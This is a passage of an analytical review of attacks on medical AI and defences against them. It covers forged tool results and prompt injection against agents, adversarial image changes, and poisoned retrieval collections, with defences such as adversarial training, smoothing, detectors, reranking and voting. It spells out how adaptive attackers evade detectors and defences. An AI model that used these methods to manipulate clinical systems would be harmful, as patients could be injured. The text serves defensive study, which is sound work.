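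Six models accepted the forged structure in 31% to 43% of tests with JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of tests with web-page data. Injected commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts against leading defences for agents, but forged data succeeded in up to 50%. The researchers demonstrated attacks on real browsing and coding agents, including Claude in Chrome, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. In one attack, a forged tool result led a coding agent to accept a change to a program without reviewing the code.

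None of these was a medical agent, but a clinical record has similar parts. In the referral letter, an attacker could imitate the start of a new entry signed by a senior doctor, or the output of a drug-interaction check that reports no problem. The agent would then skip the real check as if it had already run it. The attacker would need to know the format the hospital's software uses, which is harder to learn from outside than the address of a web page. The model may reveal some of it, since the system prompt typically describes the agent's tools. The life-cycle review cites an experiment in which a multi-turn conversation raised the success rate of attacks on ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%, and warns that leaked prompts help attackers write better injections.

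### When every agent reads the same record

Some medical systems assign several agents different clinical roles and let them discuss a case. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that text in the patient record reaches all the agents at once, so an instruction hidden there may leave none of them able to give an independent second opinion. In earlier studies of such systems, the attack started in one agent or in the discussion, so the other agents still had clean input and could disagree.

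Suppose three agents vote, and a hidden instruction misleads each of them 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the agents use the same model and the same wording misleads them all together, the vote is wrong in 10% of cases, as often as a single agent. Using different models would help to the extent that they fail on different wordings. Giving one agent the original laboratory and pharmacy data without the free-text notes would help more, as long as the attacker could not write to those systems too.

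## How much do hardened models and detectors protect image analysis?

Researchers have studied defences against altered images for longer than those against planted text. A developer can train the model to tolerate small changes, clean each image before the model reads it, or use random noise to prove that small changes cannot alter the answer. A hospital can also run a tampering detector. All of these defences are designed for small, computed changes rather than forged tumours.

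### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training makes the attacker's procedure part of training. The developer looks for parameters *θ* that solve a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change within the budget that gives the worst answer, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for parameters that keep even that answer good. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the developer approximates the solution with PGD. For each batch of images, the training software attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

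Training with PGD is slow because each step needs its own gradient. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) estimate that training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. They hardened classifiers for five kinds of medical image, with *ε* at 4 grey levels out of 255, and tested them with AutoAttack, a set of strong automated attacks. The table shows the two tasks in which hardening reduced accuracy the most. The scores give each diagnosis equal weight, however rare it is.

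| Task | Model | Unaltered images | Images with ordinary faults | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides | Hardened | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal OCT scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | about 0% |
| Retinal OCT scans | Hardened | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Mouton and colleagues investigated why hardening lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They used PGD to push each training image towards a randomly chosen diagnosis, then labelled it with that diagnosis. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new model trained on them was then tested on unaltered images with the correct labels. It scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The model could have learned this only from the faint patterns that PGD had added. Those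 patterns therefore contain real diagnostic information, even though people can't see them and an attacker can easily reverse them. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore the patterns, which makes it harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered images.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work showing that accuracy and robustness can unavoidably conflict for some kinds of data. It also lists methods that reduce the conflict, such as training on extra unlabelled images.

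For the tissue slides, hardening lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on unaltered images and raises it by 57.5 points on attacked ones. If all errors were equally harmful, hardening would reduce total harm only if attackers altered more than about 18% of the images. If an error caused by an attack did ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold would still be about 2%. The images in this study were only 32 pixels wide, so the figures for full-size scans could be quite different.

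The protection also depends on how much the attack changes each pixel. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a hardened classifier of everyday photographs was 94% accurate with no attack, 83% when each pixel could change by up to 2 grey levels, 69% at 4 and 48% at 8. MedFocusLeak, the background attack on vision-language models, changes pixels by up to 16 levels.

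### SafeMed-R1

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a vision-language model that answers multiple-choice questions about medical images. They started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and used about 71,000 questions for training and 18,000 for testing, covering eight types of image. One version answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. They trained the reasoning version to imitate correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward well-argued reasoning, with PGD attacks in both stages. For comparison, they also trained both versions without attacks.

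| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B as released | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary training, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary training, reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| SafeMed-R1, reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The hardened reasoning model lost 7 points under attack, while the ordinary one lost 69. Hardening lowered the score on unaltered images by less than 3 points, so by the same calculation as before, it would do more good than harm if attackers altered more than about 4.5% of images. Training on 16 high-end graphics cards took only a third longer, 192 hours instead of 144 for each type of image. This is probably in part because the attack used in training had only five steps and, in the first stage, applied to only half of the batches.

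Pramana and colleagues give the settings for the attacks used in training but not for those used in the test, so the strength of the attack the model withstood is hard to judge. The training attacks took five steps of 0.002, with a limit of 0.01, and were applied to the input embeddings. A limit on embeddings has no fixed equivalent in grey levels, so these results can't be compared directly with those for attacks on pixels.

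The ordinary models' results also suggest that the attack was fairly weak. These models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give with four options per question. An attack in full control of a model should make it wrong nearly every time, as PGD did in the 2018 experiments on images of eyes, lungs and skin.

Another puzzle is that the released model did much better under attack than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of SafeMed-R1's 59-point advantage may therefore come from repairing damage caused by the fine-tuning. Its advantage over the released model under attack was 25 points.

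Pramana and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning makes a model more robust. Their evidence is that the hardened reasoning model did 2 points better than the hardened direct one. Without hardening, the reasoning model did 1 point worse.

The paper tests only PGD attacks on the image. It does not test attacks through the question, attacks designed to disrupt the reasoning, or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest image change that fools the model. It also describes adding a mathematical guarantee through randomised smoothing, but reports no guaranteed radius for any image.

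### Cleaning the image first

Adversarial training requires access to the model, which hospitals that buy finished software usually lack. They could still blur or filter each image before the model processes it, to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the anatomy.

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and a radiologist's with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

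One attack adds noise resembling speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound, near the edge of the lump. The other splits the image into wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine and shifts those of medium fineness, which carry much of the tissue's texture. In both, the attacker queried the model up to 500 times per image and kept the most damaging version.

| Condition | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack |
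|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Average over five rescaled, blurred copies | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over five varied copies | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The blur and median filter recovered 36% of the quality lost to the speckle attack, and the other two methods recovered 28% to 29%. No method produced a statistically significant recovery against the frequency attack, but with only 31 test images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed. Dietrich and McShannon rightly call that result inconclusive.

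They describe the loss of accuracy on unattacked images as negligible, because the Dice score hardly changed. But the filter made the model draw larger outlines. The share of the lump inside the outline rose from 76% to 81%, while the share of the outlined area that was lump fell from 81% to 76%. These changes nearly cancel out in the Dice score but could matter to a doctor checking whether a lump has grown. The changes also suggest that, under attack, the model recovered some of the tissue by drawing larger outlines.

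The attacker in this study had an unrealistic advantage because they used the radiologist's outline to search for the most damaging noise. But the test was also too easy on the defences, because the attacker prepared every image against the undefended model.

### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every possible change up to a certain size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and lets the model classify them all. It then returns the most common answer:

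*g*(*x*) = the class *c* that maximises P( *f*(*x* + *η*) = *c* ), with *η* drawn from *N*(0, *σ*²*I*)

Here *f* is the original model, *g* is the smoothed one, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. Let *p*A be the probability of the most common answer and *p*B that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

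*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this result to Cohen and colleagues (2019). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered version largely overlap, so the two sets of votes cannot differ much. In the worst case, a change of length *r* lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*A) by *r*/*σ* and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*B) by the same amount. The two answers tie when these values become equal, and solving for *r* gives the formula.

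With *σ* = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. The invisible change in the earlier example moved each of 50,176 pixels by one level (1/255), so its length is √50,176/255, or 0.88, which is too large for the guarantee to cover. The guarantee would cover a one-level change to about 6,700 of those pixels. If each pixel changed by 16 levels, the most MedFocusLeak allows, it would cover only 26 pixels.

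To extend the radius to 0.88 with stronger noise, the defender would have to raise *σ* to 0.69, or about 175 grey levels. Even a *σ* of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, enough to hide a faint lesion. Keeping *σ* at 0.25 for the same radius would require the model to give the same answer for about 99.98% of noisy copies. To establish that with 95% confidence, the software would have to classify more than 13,000 copies without a disagreement.

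Smoothing is already slow at ordinary settings. According to *RRISE* (2026), the 2019 work used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and took over 1,500 hours on a graphics card to certify 50,000 photographs, or nearly two minutes each. The model also has to work on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that the share of images with a correct, guaranteed answer drops sharply if developers train the model only on clean images.

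A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because smoothing guarantees only that small changes to the image won't alter it. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt* that smoothing also leaves the model's confidence unprotected. If a clinic sends every result below 80% confidence to a specialist, an attacker could change who reviews the scan by raising or lowering the confidence, without changing the diagnosis.

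Fillioux and colleagues propose a limit on how much a model's confidence and accuracy can differ when an image is altered by a change of length 0.1 or less. They group predictions by confidence and calculate a limit for each group. In tests with three sizes of one network design, on images similar to the training data, the limit held for 90% to 99% of groups. It is not guaranteed to hold, because the calculation uses the slope at the original image to estimate how confidence changes nearby. The limits were also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual error on a scale from 0 to 1.

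### Detectors and rare attacks

A detector flags images that look altered, without changing the model. It can examine the network's internal activity, where computed perturbations often leave unusual patterns, or compare the model's answers for several slightly different copies of the image. An altered image may sit close to a boundary between diagnoses, so blurring or shifting it can change the answer. Dietrich and McShannon suggest sending cases to a human when the answers differ, but did not measure how many attacks this would catch.

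Ma and colleagues' near-perfect detection of altered medical images came from tests with large numbers of attacks. In a hospital, where attacks are presumably rare, false alarms would swamp the real ones, as with forged scans and false glucose readings. Suppose that attackers alter 10 scans in a million, and that a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

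false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, staff need more than 330 hours to find nine or ten altered scans, and they may stop taking the alarms seriously long before they finish.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Showing that a detector had a rate this low would take around 300,000 clean scans without a false alarm. Tests on a few thousand images can't distinguish such a detector from a much worse one.

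The same detector would be far more useful to an insurer investigating a suspicious clinic. If 10 of the clinic's 1,000 scans were altered, the detector would raise about 20 alarms, half of them real. False alarms also matter less if the response is automatic and easy, such as fetching the original file from the scanner and comparing it with the flagged scan.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

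The detection rate in that calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who has a copy of it can include its score in the search:

choose *δ* to maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) − *λ* *D*(*x* + *δ*)

Here *D* is the detector's suspicion score and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The search favours changes that mislead the model but keep *D* low. An attacker facing a blurring filter treats it as the first layer of the model and computes the gradient through both. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

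An adaptive attacker may not need to know how the defence works. In the thyroid study, the attacker improved each image by querying the model. If a hospital put a filter in front of that model, the attacker's queries would also pass through the filter, and the search would keep whatever noise still worked. The 36% recovery therefore applies to an attacker who prepared the image before the filter was installed, or on another copy of the model. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that adaptive attacks could be more effective.

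A weak attack can make a model look protected when it isn't. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested models that look for malaria parasites in photographs of blood cells. They compressed one model to run on cheap devices by storing its parameters as 8-bit whole numbers. Under the one-step FGSM attack, the compressed model's accuracy was 68% and the original's was 15%, so compression seemed to work as a defence. But the compressed model's accuracy fell to 0% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to about 8 grey levels.

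Hasan and colleagues attribute the first result to gradient masking, which obscures the slope an attacker needs without making the model harder to fool. They argue that rounding to whole numbers flattens the slope. But their written procedure computes both attacks on the original model, which does no such rounding. A simpler explanation is that the one-step attack transferred poorly to the compressed model and the 20-step attack transferred well. In either case, the FGSM result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a determined attacker.

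The compressed model did better against a black-box attacker. It still scored 81% when the researchers computed the changes on a network of a different design, even with changes of up to about 25 grey levels. This fits Bortsova and colleagues' finding that attacks often transfer less well between designs. Relying on this protection would be unwise, though, because an attacker could try other substitute networks.

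*RRISE* says that defences without a proof remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and Fillioux and colleagues write that stronger attacks frequently break them. A defence with a proof holds against any attack within the radius the proof covers, however the attacker adapts. For every other defence, a success rate means little unless the testers tried hard to defeat the defence. None of the medical defences described in this section has passed such a test.

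### Ordinary faults are a different test

Motion, poor exposure and file compression also alter medical images. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle 40 such faults, each applied at up to five levels of severity. Twelve of the faults, such as blur and noise, can affect any image. The other 28 are specific to particular techniques, such as streaks from metal implants in CT or uneven staining of tissue slides.

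On questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy without faults, 67%, but lost an average of 36 points with them. The medical models and GPT-4o-mini lost fewer than 8 points, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost only 3. The Gemini figure is uncertain because it conflicts with the paper's breakdown by type of fault. A 36-point loss for Gemini would put the models' average loss across all faults above 10 points, but the largest average loss for any type of fault is about 8.

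Fine-tuning often made models more fragile. Cui and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, to teach two versions of MedGemma to mark where a finding is. When the images had faults, one version's accuracy fell from 65% to 22% and the other's from 69% to 29%. In models that outline organs and lesions, LoRA led to nearly twice the loss of quality that full retraining did. Pramana and colleagues also used LoRA, which might help explain why their ordinary fine-tuned models did so badly under attack, though neither study tested this.

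A fault benchmark measures the average loss over changes that occur without regard to the model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that causes the greatest loss. Good results on such a benchmark therefore do not show that a model can resist an attacker. The malaria model, for example, scored 98.2% under the most severe blur but 0% under PGD, which changes the image far less visibly.

However, hardening against attacks can also help with faulty images. In four of the five tasks studied by Mouton and colleagues, all except pneumonia, the hardened models did better than ordinary ones on these images. For retinal scans, hardening gained 33 points on faulty images and lost 10 on clean ones, so it would be worthwhile if about a quarter of a clinic's scans were as poor as those in the benchmark. Poor scans are a more plausible reason to use hardening than attacks, which would justify it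 only at a rate of 15%. But the researchers did not try training an ordinary model on faulty images, which might achieve the same gain with much smaller drawbacks.

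## What stops planted documents and hidden instructions?

A developer can train an image model to tolerate small changes, but a small change to text can be enough for an attack. Replacing "halve" with "double" in a guideline, for example, makes its advice dangerous. Defenders therefore look at where a text came from, whether other passages agree with it, and what the model can do after reading it. Most tests of these defences use general-knowledge questions, so the results may not hold for medical ones.

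### Controlling the collection

A hospital that runs its own collection can limit who may add items and have a second person approve each one. It can also keep dated versions, so that if someone finds a false item, staff can restore an earlier version and look up which answers used the item. Keeping versions limits how long the damage lasts and helps staff find the patients affected, but it doesn't prevent an attack.

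A source allow-list restricts the retriever to documents from publishers that the hospital has approved. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the sources in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, by how easily an outsider could have added misinformation. They classed open web crawls, GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable, and PubMed as stable because the US National Library of Medicine regulates it. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but noted that vandalism of its less popular articles may go undetected. Those articles probably include some on rare diseases.

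An allow-list makes a system's sources less complete and less up to date. Tests without retrieval give a rough idea of the most accuracy a hospital could lose. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, a small open model, questions about recent news. It answered 61% correctly with Google results and 2% without them. On Natural Questions, a set of general search questions, it answered 57% and 10%. An allow-list would reduce accuracy much less than this, mainly on new or unusual subjects. A collection that staff review once a month could miss a drug-safety warning for weeks, which puts patients at risk even if nobody attacks the system. The hospital could admit regulators' alerts immediately and hold everything else for review.

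Patient records are harder to control because a hospital has to accept letters from outside clinics. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* advises developers to document the source systems and time periods of the notes they use for training. Similar labels on retrieved notes would let software treat an outside letter differently from the hospital's own laboratory results.

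Researchers have paid more attention to what happens after a false document gets in than to keeping it out. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defences, all of which act only after the document is in the collection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) leaves provenance checks and limits on the number of passages per source to future work. Neither paper measures how many attacks an allow-list of approved sources would stop. An adaptive attacker would probably target an approved source or steal the login of someone who can add documents.

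### Comparing passages with each other

A planted document that copies the question ranks high, but it may have little in common with the genuine passages around it. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this difference to rerank the results. Their software retrieves ten documents instead of five and links each pair with a weight:

*w*ᵢⱼ = max( sim(*i*, *j*) − *α* [ sim(*i*, *q*) + sim(*j*, *q*) ], 0 )

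Here sim(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between two documents, *q* is the question, and *α*, set to 0.4, controls the penalty for resembling the question. Each document then receives a score from the documents linked to it:

*s*ᵢ = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ / *W*ⱼ) *s*ⱼ

*W*ⱼ is the total weight of document *j*'s links, *n* is the number of documents and *d* is 0.85. The software repeats the calculation until the scores settle, then passes the top five documents to the model. Google's original PageRank method ranked web pages in a similar way.

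Suppose nine documents are genuine and one is planted. Zheng and colleagues give average similarities of 0.82 between genuine documents and 0.35 between a genuine and a planted one. If each genuine document has a similarity of 0.6 to the question and the planted one has 0.9, the link between two genuine documents is 0.82 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.34. The link between a genuine and a planted document would be 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9) = −0.25, so it is set to zero. The genuine documents then score 0.1 each and the planted one scores 0.015, so it ranks last and the model never receives it.

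The table shows results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on three general question sets, with one planted document per question. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Question set | Success of a false claim | Success of a planted command | Correct answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% → 3.0% | 98% → 2% | 58.6% → 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% → 8.5% | 88% → 1% | 76.0% → 75.3% |
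| HotpotQA | 59% → 10% | 100% → 27% | 64.3% → 50.0% |

GRADA added only about 0.05 seconds per question. It did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, as many clinical questions do. For example, a model may need one passage about pregnancy and another about drug interactions to answer whether an antibiotic is safe for a pregnant woman with epilepsy. Those passages may have little in common, so GRADA could discard one of them.

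GRADA also assumes that most of the retrieved documents are genuine. Zheng and colleagues planted only one because, with five, the retriever returned only planted documents and the attack always worked. In *GuardRAG* (2026), planted documents were closer to each other than to genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases, so several of them could link up in GRADA's graph and raise each other's scores. GuardRAG looks for and removes such tight clusters, but copies of the same genuine guideline might also form one.

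Some of the attackers in the GRADA tests knew the retriever, but none designed an attack to defeat GRADA. Such an attack could copy a real guideline and change only the dose, so that the planted document resembled its neighbours. The M³Att attack on chest X-ray collections does something similar with images, and the filters that Yang and colleagues tried did little to stop it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes another attack, Confundo, which trains a model to write planted text that survives reranking and paraphrasing.

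Results from tests with adaptive attackers are mixed:

- *TriShieldRAG* combines three layers of defence. They cut the success of an existing attack from 79% to 1% but failed against an attacker who adapted. The paper blames layers that judge the retrieved passages as a group, because one trick can defeat them all.
- Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, faced an attacker who reworded the planted text to avoid their filter. Adding a consistency check by a language model lowered the success rate from 32% to 15%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.
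- *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter resisted rewording, and planted passages made deliberately unlike each other, better than earlier defences did.

All three used general questions. Xian and colleagues did test their distance-based detector on medical collections, but not against an adaptive attacker.

A low attack success rate can also hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence, and found that systems sometimes gave the attacker's answer only when the defence was in place. They also found that the definition of success could change which defence looked best. Zheng and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, which would include responses that mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

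### Voting across passages

If a model reads all its passages together, one false passage can affect how it uses the others. RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

Suppose a clinician asks about metformin in kidney disease, and the retriever returns five passages. The model answers from each passage separately, and the majority answer wins. Each genuine passage leads it to answer "lower the dose", and each planted one "double the dose". "Lower the dose" wins 4 to 1 if one passage is planted and 3 to 2 if two are, but "double the dose" wins 3 to 2 if three are.

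For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove when an attack must fail. Let *k* be the number of passages and *k*′ the most an attacker can plant among them. The planted passages push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the defender counts the votes of the *k* − *k*′ that remain. If the leading answer is ahead by more than *k*′ votes, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With five passages and one planted, four genuine ones remain. A 4–0 vote is safe because the lead is more than one. If the vote is 2–1 and the fourth passage doesn't address the question, the lead is only one and there is no guarantee.

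The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. However, it assumes that the attacker controls no more than *k*′ of the retrieved passages, and the defence protects the majority answer whether or not that answer is true. To produce correct answers, the system also needs more useful genuine passages than planted ones.

Voting among retrieved passages requires enough genuine ones, which a rare disease may not provide. If only one genuine passage addresses the question, one planted passage ties the vote and two win it. For a new drug, the label, the press release and the first trial report may all rely on the manufacturer's data, in which case the three passages amount to one source. Voting can also suppress correct new information, because older pages that recommend a drug can outvote a genuine warning issued this week by 4 to 1. The software could count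 independent sources instead of passages and decline to answer when there are too few, but clinicians would then get the least help with questions for which references are hardest to find.

Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that recur often enough, and prompts the model to answer again from the keywords alone. In medical advice, this could drop an important qualification such as "only if" or "unless".

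The table shows the results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them planted. "Guaranteed" means the answer was correct whatever the planted passage contained.

| Questions | Correct, ordinary RAG, no attack | Correct, RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Recent news, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 57% | 56% | 31% |

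The guarantee is a lower limit, and real attacks did less damage than it allows for. On short-answer news questions, a planted command succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary RAG and 12% of the time against RobustRAG. In a test with another model, the guaranteed share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

Zheng and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tested the keyword method with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without an attack, the method lowered accuracy from 76% to 59% on MS MARCO but raised it slightly on HotpotQA. Xiang and colleagues used Google results, which may have repeated the answer more often than the passages in Zheng's collections, and scored answers less strictly.

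*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a RobustRAG-style defence with a single planted document that had not been adapted to the defence. The attack still worked for 43%, 39% and 20% of questions in three general question sets. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only questions on which the genuine passages agree by a large enough margin, but it shows how many questions can fall outside the guarantee. None of these voting tests used medical questions.

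### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Checking a model's finished answer can catch a false claim regardless of how it reached the model. Alber and colleagues built such a check from a biomedical knowledge graph with 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts. Each triplet stores a fact, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".

GPT-4 extracts triplets from the model's answer. An embedding model then finds the closest concepts and relations in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting triplet, the program flags the statement as potentially harmful. It reverses this rule for negative statements. For example, "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triplet in which aspirin treats it.

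The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if only ten of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch nine of them and also flag about 560 harmless answers. In its tested form, it could help screen suspicious text but would be hard to use on every answer.

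Alber and colleagues designed their defence for an attack on training data, in which false medical articles replaced as little as 0.001% of the training text. The method also applies to planted documents because it checks only the model's output. It may catch a smaller share of them, because the false articles openly contradicted medical knowledge, whereas a planted report can make a subtler change to severity or follow-up. The relations listed in the paper, such as "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", do not include doses. A check based on them could flag thalidomide for morning sickness but miss a doubled dose of metformin, since metformin does treat diabetes.

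A general graph also doesn't show whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. *CuraView* (2026) verifies medical text against graphs of patient-specific evidence, which could catch an error about an allergy if the attacker has not altered the patient record used to build the graph.

The graph also needs protection. Alber and colleagues used one that a program compiled from PubMed papers and abstracts, so a false paper could corrupt both the retrieved evidence and the check on it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could do this with papers written by a language model. Someone also has to update the graph, or it will flag true statements about new drugs. Alber and colleagues tested their check on medical text, but not against an attacker who knew what the graph contained.

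### Separating instructions from data

A hidden instruction can cause harm even if every medical fact in the document is true. Many defences try to make the model treat retrieved text as information rather than instructions. They may put special markers around trusted text, repeat the user's request after the document, or train the model on examples of planted commands. These defences still depend on the model to distinguish trusted instructions from retrieved text.

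Defences against prompt injection have held up badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to bypass a model's safeguards). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the tasks were not medical. These defences may still stop someone who copies an old attack, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them where a single successful attack could injure a patient.

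Results from medical tests are little more reassuring. In Lee and colleagues' *MPIB* benchmark, severe harm remained common under direct injection even with simple defences. The benchmark also includes harmless and borderline requests. Without them, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) instead explores translating a medical model's internal activity into words that a monitor can examine, which might expose attacks that are not apparent from its answers.

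A developer can also design the software so that untrusted text never reaches the step where it could do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) uses the example of a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor, or uses them to search a collection, and then explains the reply to the patient. If the patient's original message stays in the model's input, a command hidden in it could change that explanation.

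| Design | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the patient's message before the model reads the reply | Details missing from the summary | Commands that survive in the summary, or that enter through the search |
| Delete the summary too | The model can't relate the reply to the patient's symptoms | False statements about symptoms |
| Restrict the summary to fixed fields | Symptoms that don't fit the form | False values in the fields |

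A temperature field that accepts only numbers blocks hidden commands, but someone can still enter a false temperature. Choi and colleagues' forged-data attacks show why blocking commands is not enough. Discharge letters also contain too much free text to fit into a form without losing information.

*Cordon-MAS* proposes information-flow control for retrieval, which means setting rules for where untrusted text may go. A hospital could have one model, with no access to tools, read outside letters and pass only fixed fields to a second model that has the ordering tool. Like the chatbot designs, this limits what an attack can reach instead of relying on a model to recognise the attack. For hospitals, this is still a proposal, and there are no attack success rates from clinical use.

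### Permissions and fixed rules

An agent with no email tool cannot email a patient's history, whatever instructions a web page contains. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. Separate software should check whether each tool call is allowed before it runs. For example, a discharge assistant could draft instructions and prepare medication changes, but it would need a clinician's approval before updating the medication list or sending a referral.

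An adaptive attacker can't use text to make this software grant a permission, but can still misuse the permissions the agent already has. If an agent is only allowed to renew existing prescriptions, an attacker can't make it start a new opioid, but could make it renew a drug that the patient should have stopped. Requiring a clinician's approval may prevent this, but only if the clinician notices the problem.

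Fixed rules can restrict the content of an order too. Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of the blood thinner warfarin a day, and a hidden instruction leads the agent to order 10 mg. A rule that sets a maximum of 10 mg would allow the order, but a rule that blocks any increase of more than 20% would stop it, as long as the software takes the current dose from the pharmacy record and not from the model. The software could also use a table of dangerous drug combinations to block an order for ibuprofen with warfarin.

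An attacker who knows the rules can try to stay within them. Four successive increases of 20% would raise the dose from 5 mg to 10.4 mg, so the software also needs a limit on the total change over several months. Such limits will sometimes delay a genuine increase, so a pharmacist or doctor would need a way to override them.

Fixed rules are only as reliable as the data they use. If an attacker changes a kidney test result in the laboratory system, a correct rule can approve a dangerous dose of metformin. Many clinical decisions, such as which diagnosis to investigate first or whether a patient needs another scan, also have no simple numerical limit for a rule to check. The life-cycle review offers recommendations but no experiments. The case for permission limits and fixed rules therefore rests on how ordinary software enforces access, not on tests of clinical agents against adaptive attackers.

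## Would a clinician notice a manipulated AI?

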